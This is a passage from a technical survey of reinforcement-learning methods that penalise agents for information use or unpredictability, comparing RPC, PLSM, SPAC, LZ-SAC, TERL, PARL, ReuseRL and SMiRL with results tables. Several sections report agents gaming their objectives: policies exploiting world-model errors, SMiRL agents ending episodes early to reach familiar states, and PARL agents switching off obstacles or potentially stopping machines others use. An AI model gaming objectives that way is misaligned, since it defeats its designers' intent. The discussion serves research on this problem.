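A world model is a learned model of how an environment behaves. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes world modelling and policy learning as distinct but closely related. In most methods the agent learns a model and uses it to choose or practise actions, but is not rewarded for making the environment's behaviour easier to model.

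*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) treats DreamerV3 as representative of such methods. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Its encoder receives the current input and a recurrent summary of the past, and a second network predicts the encoder's representation from the summary alone. The training loss includes the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the predicted one, which RPC also penalizes.

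DreamerV3 differs in that it uses the divergence to train only the world model. It trains the policy on imagined sequences to maximise predicted return plus a small entropy bonus. A driving policy trained this way would therefore gain nothing in this objective from leaving a longer gap just to make the traffic easier to predict.

Hafner and colleagues also handle the failures of joint training differently. They use the divergence twice, once to train the prediction with the representation held fixed, and once, at a tenth of the weight, to train the representation with the prediction held fixed. The prediction therefore adapts to the representation more than the representation adapts to it, whereas RPC weights the two equally. This method is called KL balancing and, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), dates from DreamerV2.

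Their second device, free bits, stops both copies from training the networks once the divergence falls below 1 nat (1.44 bits) per step. This keeps the model from making its predictions trivial by discarding information. It also means that DreamerV3 is not trained to compress below 1.44 bits, nearly five times the 0.3 bits per observation that RPC used on Walker.

DreamerV3 also protects its representations by reconstructing the input from them, which penalises collapse and merged outcomes even when no reward depends on the difference. But the model then uses capacity on irrelevant detail too. It uses discrete variables instead of Gaussians, and mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into both the encoder's output and the prediction. With 32 categories, this limits the log ratio for one variable to about 11.6 bits, whereas RPC's clamped Gaussians allow far larger ratios.

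A policy trained in a learned model can also exploit the model's mistakes. Ghugare and colleagues note that agents often seek out the states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) suggests this as one possible reason why driving policies trained in a very expressive model were less robust in a more realistic simulator. RPC's policy trains on real transitions, where a wrong prediction normally lowers the policy's reward.

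*RePo* (2023) is closer to RPC. It is a Dreamer-style method that drops image reconstruction, limits how unpredictable the representation can be, and automatically tunes the multiplier on that limit, much as RPC tunes λ. But the policy still trains separately on predicted rewards, with no penalty for the bits it uses. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) keeps the same separation, since its dynamics loss shapes the representation but its policy loss has no term for the model's accuracy.

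### Penalising the prediction rule

Saanum and colleagues penalise something else, namely how much the predicted change in the representation depends on the current state. Their model, PLSM, predicts the change Δₜ from the action and a short code hₜ, which a query network computes from zₜ and aₜ. The loss is

‖zₜ₊₁ − (zₜ + Δₜ)‖² + β‖hₜ‖².

The second term limits I(zₜ;Δₜ|aₜ), the information about the state that the model uses to predict an action's effect. If the accelerator always adds the same amount to the car's speed, this information can be zero. The representation can still contain the exact speed and position, because the penalty does not apply to zₜ itself.

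The two methods measure simplicity differently. Suppose the lead car follows a complicated schedule that the model can predict exactly from the current representation. Once the model has learned the schedule, RPC adds no further penalty for tracking it, while PLSM penalises the intricate dependence on the state at every step. PLSM also leaves the policy's reward unchanged, so it does not train the agent to seek situations in which its actions have simple effects.

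PLSM alone does not prevent collapse, so Saanum and colleagues combined it with methods that either predict the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder or push the representations of different states apart. Adding PLSM to the planning method TD-MPC improved returns on four of five control tasks. On 26 Atari games, PLSM raised the average score from 61.5% to 67.1% of the human level, though scores fell on some games.

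PLSM's penalty did not improve predictions in Pong, where the agent has no control over the opponent's paddle. Exempting half of the representation from the penalty helped there. According to the paper, PLSM can ignore things that the agent's actions do not predict, even if they matter for the task. RPC would keep such information if it raised the return enough. PLSM also has to be tuned for each setting, with β ranging from 0.0000001 to 5 across the experiments, while RPC's designer sets a budget in bits and the algorithm sets λ.

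### Staying close to a planner

Serra-Gomez and colleagues' PO-MPC adds a penalty to the policy's objective, but only for departing from a planner's choice of actions. If the policy and the planner choose the same actions, the penalty is zero even in chaotic traffic, whereas RPC would penalize every unpredicted detail that the encoder passed on.

The KL penalty also has a different purpose, which is to keep the policy near actions whose values the agent can estimate reliably. PO-MPC uses two Q functions. An ordinary one scores plans, and a second one, which includes the KL penalty, trains the policy.

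In PO-MPC, the policy's training target also shifts, because the replay buffer holds plans from many earlier versions of the planner. BMPC, a 2025 method that trains the policy only to imitate the planner, periodically refreshes a small part of its stored plans. Serra-Gomez and colleagues instead learn a default that gives the policy a single distribution to follow in each state.

On a set of humanoid robot tasks, the typical return was 255 with no penalty, 532 at λ = 0.1, 723 at λ = 1, 744 at λ = 9, and 590 for BMPC, which corresponds to an infinite λ. The intervals around these figures overlap widely, but some penalty clearly helped on several individual tasks. The best λ varied by task, and PO-MPC has no budget from which to set it. Serra-Gomez and colleagues chose it by hand and suggest learning it during training.

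## Charging for whole sequences of actions or states

Robust predictable control (RPC) makes an agent's representations easy to predict, and its actions become regular only as a side effect. Other methods charge for the trajectory itself, which is the sequence of actions the agent takes or states it passes through. They differ mainly in what information their predictors receive, which determines what the agent can do without being charged.

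### Predicting actions from earlier actions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum and colleagues train a small transformer φ to predict each action from up to 20 earlier ones. Their agent, the Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC), extends soft actor-critic (SAC) and maximises the reward

r̃ₜ = rₜ − λ[log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log φ(aₜ|earlier actions)].

If φ ignored the earlier actions, this would be MIRACLE's charge. Suppose a car repeatedly accelerates for three steps and then brakes for one. A default without memory charges it 0.81 bits per step, but the last three actions are enough to predict the next one, so SPAC's charge can fall to zero. A car that brakes at the same rate in response to random traffic still uses 0.81 bits per step, because its past actions don't help predict the next gap in traffic.

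On average, the charge is I(Sₜ;Aₜ|earlier actions) plus a penalty for imperfect prediction. It is therefore a learned version, with a memory of 20 actions, of the transfer-entropy charge that Tanaka and colleagues studied. Saanum and colleagues describe the expected log ratio as an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions, which holds when the default has no memory. If the default remembers earlier actions, the expected log ratio bounds only the information that the state adds about the current action once those earlier actions are known. For the car with the repeating pattern, that information is zero.

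The charge rewards the agent for reaching states where its actions will be easy to predict, for example by swinging back and forth. It also rewards actions that help the transformer predict later actions.

All this depends on the transformer being limited. In Saanum and colleagues' tasks, chance affects only the starting state. Once the opening actions have revealed that state, a perfect predictor could work out every later state from the actions alone and copy the policy exactly. The charge would then be zero, however intricate the movement. Saanum and colleagues recognise that a sophisticated enough model could learn to predict complex sequences, and suggest also charging for the model's description length, as MDL-C does for its default policy.

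### A file compressor as the prior

Their second agent, LZ-SAC, replaces the transformer with LZ4, a standard compression program. LZ4 looks for stretches of data that have occurred before and replaces each with a pair of numbers giving its length and how far back the earlier copy is. Write ℓₜ for the extra length of the compressed file when action aₜ joins the sequence. The reward is then

r̃ₜ = rₜ − λ[log π(aₜ|sₜ) + ℓₜ].

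This has the same form as SPAC's reward, with ℓₜ in place of −log φ. The first term is a log density in nats, but the published code measures ℓₜ in bytes. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms may be on different scales, and found that halving the LZ4 term slightly improved results on tasks with camera images.

Exact repeats almost never occur in continuous actions, so LZ-SAC first rounds them to two decimal places. Saanum and colleagues varied the rounding precision on three tasks. Very coarse rounding made all sequences indistinguishable to LZ4, and very fine rounding made them all equally incompressible. LZ-SAC's advantage over SAC disappeared in both cases, which is good evidence that the advantage came from compression.

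The policy takes only the current state as input, although its reward depends on past actions. Giving the policy a recurrent summary of those actions made little difference on three tasks.

### Eight control tasks

Saanum and colleagues compared their two agents with SAC, MIRACLE and RPC on eight tasks with simulated bodies, including a running cheetah, a hopper, a walker and a swimming fish. Each agent trained for a million steps with five seeds. LZ-SAC learned faster than the established methods on most tasks and often finished with a higher return. At worst, it matched SAC. Reducing SAC's entropy bonus did not bring its performance up to LZ-SAC's, so acting less randomly does not fully explain LZ-SAC's advantage.

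SPAC did best on the fish and on a two-link pendulum that has to swing upright, but it reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopper, cheetah and walker tasks. It learned to hold some joints still and switch others between two extreme positions, and its walker pushed itself along mostly with the left leg. These actions are easy to predict, but they leave out movements that would earn more reward.

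Saanum and colleagues explain the difference by noting that LZ4 can recognise repeated patterns from the start of training, while the transformer must learn each pattern before it can reward it. Joints that never move are the easiest pattern to learn. The transformer and the policy also keep adapting to each other, so SPAC's reward changes throughout training.

To test this, they trained transformers on the actions of trained LZ-SAC agents, froze them, and used them as SPAC's prior. SPAC then learned much faster and got more reward. However, a transformer trained this way already contains a good solution to the task, so the improvement could come from imitation as much as from keeping the prior fixed. The two agents' memories also differed in length. On the cheetah task, LZ4 could use up to 100 past actions, while the transformer could use up to 20.

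LZ-SAC improved on SAC in walking and running, and it also learned three robot-arm tasks faster, often solving them with a single smooth movement. On six tasks with camera images, its average score after 100,000 steps was 601, against 546 for SAC with the same image processing. It scored lower than SAC on the cheetah task (307 against 396), which is surprising because that task is one of the most periodic.

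### Return per bit, noise and open-loop control

Saanum and colleagues also measured each agent's reward per bit by making its policy deterministic and dividing its return by the entropy of its actions, pooled over time. SPAC had the highest ratio on five of the eight tasks, LZ-SAC on two, SAC on one and RPC on none. The pooled entropy equals the mutual information between state and action, but it is not the quantity that SPAC penalises. An agent that strictly alternates between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, although its last action always predicts the next. The measure particularly favours agents that hold joints still, as SPAC does. It also leaves out information that an agent encodes but does not act on, which RPC penalises.

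The noise tests added Gaussian noise at seven strengths to the agents' observations. LZ-SAC had the highest average return at every strength, but much of that lead was already there without noise, since at the strongest noise LZ-SAC kept 20% of its original return and SAC kept 17%. SPAC and MIRACLE lost a smaller share of their returns than LZ-SAC, but started lower. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the charge itself protects against noise.

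The open-loop test measured how much of a task the prior could do alone. The policy chose the first 15 actions of an episode, and then the prior generated the rest without observations. The transformer generally did best. LZ4 can't learn, so Saanum and colleagues made it favour actions that added little to the compressed length. It came close to the transformer on the running cheetah and walker, which suggests that much of running is repetition. On the fish, random actions beat the transformer until the transformer was given 25 opening actions.

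This test leaves out RPC because RPC's prior over actions is the same as SAC's. But RPC can also run open-loop on its latent dynamics model, so the test doesn't show how the two kinds of open-loop control compare.

### A dictionary of reusable phrases

A more recent method applies the idea to language models that carry out tasks over many steps. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, label each action with a skill, such as exploring, taking or delivering, and build a dictionary of skill sequences that recur in successful attempts. Their method, ReuseRL, subtracts

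λ × (number of dictionary phrases needed to write the attempt)/(maximum number of steps)

from the reward of each success. Failed attempts incur no charge, so the agent can't gain by giving up early.

Under the minimum description length principle, the total includes the bits needed to describe the dictionary as well as the attempts. Suppose there are five skills and phrases may contain up to four. Adding a four-skill phrase takes 4·log₂5 + log₂4 = 11.3 bits. An attempt that consists of that phrase twice then takes two entries from a dictionary of six, or 5.2 bits, instead of eight entries from a dictionary of five, or 18.6 bits. The saving of 13.4 bits is more than the phrase added, even if no other attempt uses it. ReuseRL finds phrases by repeatedly merging neighbouring pairs, a method similar to the one used to build vocabularies for language models, and keeps a merge only if it reduces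 the total.

If the dictionary contains only single skills, the charge is an ordinary penalty on length. Xu and colleagues compared this penalty with ReuseRL and plain GRPO on language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In a text-based cooking game, ReuseRL succeeded 81.7% of the time, plain GRPO 75.0% and the length penalty 64.0%. The agent with the length penalty often followed the recipe literally and burned ingredients that were already cooked. ReuseRL also did best in an arithmetic game, with 80.4% against 77.0% for the length penalty and 68.5% for plain GRPO.

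On household tasks in unfamiliar settings, GRPO scored 79.9%, the length penalty raised this to 91.8%, and ReuseRL's penalty raised it to 93.3%. The two penalties differ by only two scenes out of 134, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from brevity.

A dictionary learned from successes can favour whatever the agent already does well. In the cooking game, ReuseRL kept a store of past successes, most of which came from easy recipes. It solved 9.0% of hard recipes with the store and 18.5% without it. In the arithmetic game, however, removing the store lowered success to 68.9%, because single batches contained too few successes to reveal stable phrases. The designer also has to define the skills by hand for each environment, and these definitions determine which behaviours count as the same.

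### Recovering actions after the fact

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, argue that a predictor like SPAC's makes large errors because it ignores the state. Their method, TERL, charges for the entropy of the action sequence given the whole sequence of representations, H(a₁,…,a_T₋₁|z₁,…,z_T). A learned predictor q provides an upper bound, and the agent's reward becomes

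r\*ₜ = rₜ + λ log q(aₜ|zₜ,zₜ₊₁,aₜ₋₁).

The predictor is given zₜ₊₁, the representation of the state that the action produced, so it infers the action afterwards instead of forecasting it. If a car accelerates or brakes at random, its next speed shows which it did, so the charge can be zero even though nobody could have predicted the choice. The charge remains high only for features of an action that can't be inferred from the representations, such as two joint movements that cancel out.

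The objective has a second gap when a policy always takes the same action for a given representation. The representations then determine the actions, so an ideal predictor needs no further information about them, however erratic the policy is. Any preference for regular gaits has to come from the predictor's limitations, as with SPAC's transformer.

TERL also keeps SAC's entropy bonus, which starts at 0.1 per nat, while λ is 0.00001 on five tasks and 0.0001 on the other. When training starts, the bonus for randomness that the next state doesn't reveal is therefore at least a thousand times the charge. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* reports that such bonuses can make learning fail on tasks that need precise, low-entropy policies. Offsetting the bonus might therefore help, but TERL's charge initially offsets almost none of it.

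You and colleagues tested TERL on six walking, running and standing tasks, with 20 seeds each. They ran RPC both in its original implementation and in their own, which shares its code base with the other agents:

| Task | TERL | RPC, new code | RPC, original | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 humanoid, walk | 137 | 26 | 34 | 5 | 85 |
| Hopper, stand | 920 | 568 | 476 | 593 | 683 |
| Walker, walk | 972 | 940 | 951 | 939 | 962 |
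| Cheetah, run | 842 | 772 | 636 | 787 | 811 |
| Humanoid, walk | 479 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 317 |
| Quadruped, walk | 918 | 842 | 598 | 595 | 738 |

TERL had the highest mean on every task, though its lead on the walker and cheetah was small. The charge may not be responsible for these results. The reward on these tasks is at most 1 per step, and even a charge of 100 nats would subtract only 0.001 at the usual λ. TERL also trains an encoder jointly with the policy and the predictor. You et al. treat SAC as the same algorithm with λ = 0, but if their SAC baseline lacks this encoder, the comparison can't separate the encoder's effect from the charge's.

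Their test of different values of λ, which sets the size of the charge, supports the same conclusion. They compressed recorded trajectories from the walker with another standard program, bzip2. Raising λ from 0.0001, as used in the main experiment, to 0.001 reduced the file size by only 2%. At 0.01 the files were half as large, so a strong enough charge does make behaviour more regular, but You and colleagues don't report how this affected the return. In the main experiment, TERL's trajectories compressed better on average than those of the other agents. However, the average includes the humanoid task, where two of the agents had hardly learned to walk, so it compares very different behaviour.

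The methods differ less in robustness than in score. When You and colleagues halved the robots' mass, TERL kept 75.5% of its return, RPC 73.7%, SAC 69.7% and LZ-SAC 66.0%. RPC kept slightly more than TERL under the strongest observation noise (79.9% against 78.8%) and was also slightly ahead under the strongest action noise.

LZ-SAC scored below SAC on all six of You and colleagues' tasks, but Saanum and colleagues found that it matched or beat SAC on all eight of theirs. Both studies included the hopper-standing and quadruped-walking tasks. Different settings may explain the conflicting results. Saanum and colleagues tuned λ for each agent and, on some tasks, the number of times each action repeats, while You and colleagues describe a search over λ only for TERL.

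### The entropy rate of the states

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, charge for the sequence of states. Their method, PARL, maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] − λh̄(π),

where h̄(π) is the entropy rate of the states under policy π. The next state depends only on the present one once the policy is fixed, so h̄ is the long-run average of the entropy of the next state given the current state. An algorithm can therefore treat this entropy as a cost at each step.

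But that cost changes with the policy, while standard theory requires a cost that depends only on the state and action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, the entropy of the next state once the action is known:

h(s,a) = −Σ P(s′|s,a) log P(s′|s,a), summing over next states s′.

Averaging several distributions can't lower their average entropy, so the surrogate never exceeds the true cost on average. The two are equal if the policy is deterministic. Call the surrogate's long-run average h̄ₛ. Standard theory guarantees that some deterministic policy π̂ minimises it, and for every other policy π,

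h̄(π̂) = h̄ₛ(π̂) ≤ h̄ₛ(π) ≤ h̄(π).

So π̂ also minimises the true entropy rate. The same argument works when the objective includes rewards, provided a deterministic policy maximises the combined objective. One always does if the reward is also a long-run average, an alternative that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe.

The theorem doesn't apply to random policies. For the earlier robot that steps left or right at random, the surrogate is zero but the entropy rate is 1 bit per step. The version of PARL based on SAC also keeps the entropy bonus, which rewards the randomness that the surrogate doesn't count.

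#### From model error to entropy

The agent doesn't know P, so it trains a network f to predict the next state. If the noise is Gaussian, entropy increases with the logarithm of the variance, and the squared prediction error estimates the variance. The estimate of the entropy is therefore

log (f(s,a) − s′)²,

up to constants. If the true noise has several peaks, this can be a poor measure of entropy, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge. The error also includes whatever the network has not yet learned, so unfamiliar states look unpredictable even when they are not.

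Jarne Ornia and colleagues train with the variance instead of its logarithm, because the logarithm can become extremely negative when a transition is deterministic. They justify this by noting that the logarithm always rises with the variance. The two measures therefore rank single steps the same way, but they can rank whole trajectories differently. Suppose one route has a squared error of 1 at every step, and another alternates between 0.01 and 3. The second has a lower average logarithm (−1.75 against 0) but a higher average squared error (1.5 against 1). The training objective therefore penalises occasional large surprises more than the entropy rate does.

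#### Results on simulated robots

The main experiments added the charge to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on three simulated robots with ten agents per setting. A moderate charge did little harm on HalfCheetah. At λ = 0.25, the deterministic policy's return was 5,687, against 5,193 for PPO, and its estimated entropy rate fell from 0.82 to −0.37, which is possible because entropies of continuous quantities can be negative. The standard deviations were above 1,000, so the difference in return could easily be chance.

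On the four-legged Ant, a charge of λ = 0.05 also left the return about the same, but λ = 0.5 reduced it from 3,014 to 1,218. The entropy rate fell by 7 nats, so the typical squared error became about a thousand times smaller. The task normally gives a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, and episodes averaged 986 steps, so most of the remaining return could come from standing almost still. The recorded trajectories stay within a tiny range of positions and angles, which is consistent with this. The Walker's return also fell steeply at high λ.

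#### Against robust predictable control

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared the SAC version of PARL with RPC, using five agents per setting:

| Robot | Measure | PARL, λ = 1 | PARL, λ = 0.5 | RPC, 2 bits | RPC, 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 11,134 | 11,015 | 5,105 | 6,004 |
| | Entropy rate | −0.02 | 0.07 | 2.94 | 2.55 |
| Ant | Return | 6,173 | 5,236 | 2,085 | 5,640 |
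| | Entropy rate | −0.70 | −0.27 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,557 | 2,645 | 2,667 | 2,457 |
| | Entropy rate | −4.28 | −3.69 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

PARL had the lower entropy rate on every robot, as expected, because it is the only method that trains on it. Its returns were clearly better only on HalfCheetah. That gap has more to do with RPC's low score than with an unusually good one for PARL, since an ordinary algorithm with a deterministic policy and no charge had a return of 10,830 there. On Ant, RPC with 5 bits scored between the two PARL agents. On Hopper, RPC with 2 bits did as well as the better PARL agent and much better than the other, though the returns varied widely.

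Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison "merely qualitative" because RPC doesn't optimise the entropy rate. They also gave RPC an identity encoder, which passes on the full state unchanged, to make the prediction models equivalent. This encoder can't save bits by leaving out information, so it is hard to say what a budget of 2 bits means here or how ordinary RPC would have performed.

The three comparisons with RPC in this group of papers mostly report returns. Eysenbach and colleagues compared agents whose representations used the same number of bits, but none of these comparisons does. The implementation also affects the results. In You and colleagues' experiments, the two versions of RPC differed by 244 points on the quadruped, more than the gap between TERL and SAC.

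### Whose randomness counts

The charges respond differently to chance events, depending on whether the agent causes them, observes them or reacts to them. Suppose a robot moves to the left or right side of a room at every step, and its movements always succeed. In some rooms, a lamp also points left or right at random. With ideal predictors, and leaving out separate entropy bonuses, the charges in bits per step would be:

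| Behaviour | SPAC | TERL | PARL's surrogate | True state entropy rate | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates sides, no lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin, no lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternates sides, ignores the lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes where the lamp points | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SPAC and RPC charge only for chance events that the robot reads from its observations. They would differ if RPC's encoder passed on the lamp's direction but the policy didn't use it, because RPC would still charge for that bit. LZ-SAC would match SPAC if its compressed lengths were ideal code lengths in the right units. TERL charges nothing in any of these cases, because the robot's last action can always be determined from its next position.

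PARL's surrogate counts the environment's randomness whether or not the robot uses it. This matters when the agent can avoid or switch off the source of the randomness, as in PARL's obstacle and slippery-floor tasks. It doesn't affect the choice between the last two behaviours, because the lamp adds 1 bit to both. Surprise minimisation, which penalises rarely visited states, would charge even the first robot 1 bit per step, because that robot spends half its time on each side.

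All four training charges are zero for the coin-tossing robot. SPAC's log π term cancels the charge for the agent's randomness, RPC's charge leaves out the coin, TERL identifies the result afterwards, and PARL's surrogate takes the action as given. ReuseRL does charge for the randomness, because it counts the phrases in a successful attempt and subtracts nothing for randomness.

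## How paying for bits changes behaviour and robustness

When the information cost is part of the reward, an agent can lower it by going somewhere else or moving differently. Pacelli and Majumdar's robot did this by driving into a wall to work out its position. Eysenbach and colleagues looked for similar effects in robust predictable control (RPC), starting with two driving simulations.

### Fewer overtakes and longer gaps

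In the first simulation, the agent earned reward for driving as fast as possible without colliding, and it could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Agents that used fewer bits per observation overtook fewer cars. Overtaking requires fairly exact information about where several other vehicles are, so a tight budget discourages it.

The second simulation kept the agent in its own lane and used a reward of (x/2000)¹⁰, where x is the distance travelled. This encourages aggressive driving, since a car that travels 10% further receives 2.6 times the reward. The agent used more bits when it was within 15 metres of another car. With a budget of 0.1 bits per observation, it avoided these situations by staying more than 30 metres behind the car in front.

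The agent lost little reward by keeping the longer gap. If a car cannot overtake, its long-run speed is limited by the car ahead, so dropping back from 15 to 30 metres loses 15 metres only once. After 2,000 metres, this lowers the reward by about 7%. The first simulation is better evidence that the charge can change behaviour even when the change loses a lot of reward, because an agent that never overtakes keeps falling further behind one that does.

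In a walking task, the agent used many more bits each time a foot touched the ground. Under a tight limit on bits, it took longer strides and so fewer steps.

### Where the bits go

Eysenbach and colleagues define the value of a new representation as the extra reward an optimal agent could earn by observing it instead of predicting it. They estimated this value and the number of bits the agent used for many states of HalfCheetah, with a budget of 10 bits per observation. They found that the agent used more bits when the observation was more valuable.

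The formula behind this result is ambiguous. It subtracts the expected return given zₜ from the expected return given zₜ₊₁. For a fixed policy, the two have the same average, so the average value of information is zero. The formula fits the definition only if the expected return given zₜ assumes that the agent acts on a prediction of zₜ₊₁. Otherwise, the result would mean that the agent used more bits when things were going better than expected.

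Eysenbach and colleagues also counted how many of the representation's 50 coordinates the agent used. An uncompressed policy used all 50, a policy with 10 bits per observation used 10, and one with 0.3 bits used 2. They measured use by the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the latent dynamics model's prediction, so a coordinate counts as unused if the model predicts it perfectly. The 0.3-bit policy's other 48 coordinates could still have carried information that the model could predict.

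### Switching off the obstacles

PARL, which penalizes the entropy rate of the states, gives the agent a reason to change its surroundings. Jarne Ornia and colleagues built two small grid worlds to test this. In both, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and -1 for a collision or for falling into lava.

In the first grid, obstacles moved about at random, and a switch could stop them. Using the switch lowered the reward for success from 1 to 0.95. Agents trained with PPO, which doesn't penalise bits, left the obstacles on and steered around them. PARL's agents consistently switched them off and then crossed freely. If the obstacles add 1 bit per step to a 20-step crossing, switching them off immediately saves nearly 20 bits, which outweighs the lost reward even with a small penalty, once λ is a little above 0.0025 per bit.

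In the second grid, part of the floor was slippery, and an agent that entered it had a 35% chance of spinning to face a random direction. Agents trained with PPO crossed the slippery area, while those trained with PARL walked around it and took almost the same path every time.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested PARL on a simulated highway, where the reward was for keeping to a desired speed and avoiding collisions:

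| Agent | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Reward per step | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 17.5 | 20.9 | 0.84 | 6.51 | −0.37 |
| PPO | 18.9 | 24.4 | 0.77 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| PARL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 0.74 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| PARL, λ = 1 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 0.71 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

PARL's agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less per step, but their episodes lasted longer, presumably because they crashed less often. An extra penalty cannot raise the return of a policy that already maximises it, so PARL's higher reward per episode suggests that PPO had not found the best policy. The standard deviations are also large, at 6.7 for PPO and 4.0 for PARL at λ = 0.1.

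Predictable driving is not always cautious, and on a roundabout the charge had the opposite effect on speed. The roundabout was the main source of unpredictability, so PARL's agents drove through it quickly and at a constant speed. One such agent averaged a speed of 3.75, with an entropy rate of −2.13, but its reward was only 18.0, while slower agents earned up to 29.3. Its episodes were also shorter than most and varied more in length, which would be consistent with more frequent crashes.

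### The dark-room problem

PARL penalises a robot for an obstacle's random motion wherever the obstacle is. It would therefore reward the robot for switching off obstacles in its way, which makes sense, but also for stopping machines that other people are using. An agent penalised for unpredictability might even do best in a place where nothing happens.

This worry predates these algorithms. Some neuroscientists think the brain works by minimising surprise, an idea known as the free energy principle. Critics object that the best way to avoid surprise would be to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection.

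RPC is less likely than PARL to make an agent favour dull surroundings, because an RPC agent can ignore a busy street without using any bits. The agent benefits from dull surroundings only when it would otherwise need information to earn its reward.

### Surprise minimisation as a test case

The clearest test is an agent with no reward except predictability. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained such agents. At each step, the agent receives the reward

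rₜ = log p_θ(sₜ₊₁),

where p_θ is a simple distribution fitted to the states that the agent has visited so far in the episode. The algorithm then adds the new state to the record and refits p_θ. The policy receives the distribution's parameters and the time step as extra inputs, because the same state can be surprising early in an episode and familiar later.

The Tetris board was four squares wide and ten high, and p_θ gave each square its own probability of being full. If a square has been full in 10% of the steps so far, the agent is charged 0.15 bits for finding it empty and 3.3 bits for finding it full. The agent can keep these charges low by keeping most of the board empty, which requires clearing rows.

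SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly this way. After 3,000 epochs it no longer lost games and did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents that sought novelty built ever more varied piles of blocks and did worse as training went on. SMiRL also learned to dodge fireballs in two levels of the shooting game Doom, and it made a simulated humanoid fall less often when standing near a cliff, on a treadmill, or on a pedestal while objects were thrown at it.

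Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that disruptive things happen whatever the agent does. They measured this by comparing the entropy of the states under different policies. In Tetris, the entropy was 17.1 for a random policy and 5.2 for SMiRL, so the agent could gain a lot by acting skilfully. In the Atari game Berzerk, it was 180.0 for a random policy, 177.1 for SMiRL and 197.2 for a novelty-seeking agent. They expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games, where little happens unless the agent makes it happen.

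Even in the unstable games, the agents found something like a dark room. In Doom, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues stopped this by making the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers made a lost game clear the board without ending the episode. The agents' impressive behaviour therefore depended partly on these changes to the games.

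*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem more directly. In a game with randomly moving butterflies, a surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them, which left fewer moving things to observe. In a maze where nothing moved, it stood still. A surprise-maximising agent explored the maze and found the goal, but it avoided catching butterflies.

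Their own agent chooses between minimising and maximising surprise at the start of each episode. It favours the option that produces the larger percentage difference between the entropy of its states and that of a random agent's. In the maze, this led it to maximise surprise, and it consistently reached the goal. The rule measures how much the agent can control its surroundings, but doesn't measure whether the change is useful. On a small butterfly map, the two options changed the entropy by about the same amount, although the agent caught butterflies under only one of them.

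*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) trains two policies that take turns controlling one body. The Explore policy earns reward when the Control policy encounters surprising observations, and the Control policy earns reward for returning to predictable ones. A dark room no longer satisfies both, because the Explore policy keeps leaving it. In the paper's illustration, the Control policy eventually picks up a key and locks the door to a room full of randomly moving objects so that the Explore policy can't go back in. This skill is useful in a game, but it keeps the agent's surroundings predictable by restricting what another decision-maker can do.

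### Replies to the dark-room problem

Defenders of the free energy principle reply that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of states from how surprising they are under the agent's model, which can include innate expectations such as being fed. Most animals would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that this varies by species, since a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives a similar answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's recent version of the objection.

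This reply doesn't work for SMiRL, which fits p_θ to whatever the agent has just experienced. After a few steps in a dark room, p_θ predicts darkness. Berseth and colleagues found that they could start p_θ from chosen examples, such as a desired pattern of Tetris blocks or recordings of walking, and the agent then tried to reproduce them. But the designer has to supply the examples, so they serve much the same purpose as a reward.

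In a different reply, *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term has reason to gather information now, and that this curiosity leads it out of the dark room. SMiRL can also accept short-term surprise. In the game HauntedHouse, it searched for randomly placed doors to reach a room that its pursuers couldn't enter. However, an agent in a room that will stay dark forever has nothing to learn that would lower its future surprise. Another suggestion is that agents leave because they optimistically expect something better outside, but *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that the same kind of optimism would explain why an agent entered the dark room.

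In methods with a task reward, the agent weighs that reward against the charge for bits. Suppose a robot can earn 1 per step in a workshop, where it needs 4 bits per step, or nothing in a cupboard, where it needs no bits. It prefers the workshop as long as λ, the charge per bit, is below 0.25. If the robot instead has a budget of 1 bit per step on average, it does best by spending a quarter of its time in the workshop and the rest in the cupboard. PARL's four-legged Ant, which barely moved when λ was high, may be a similar case.

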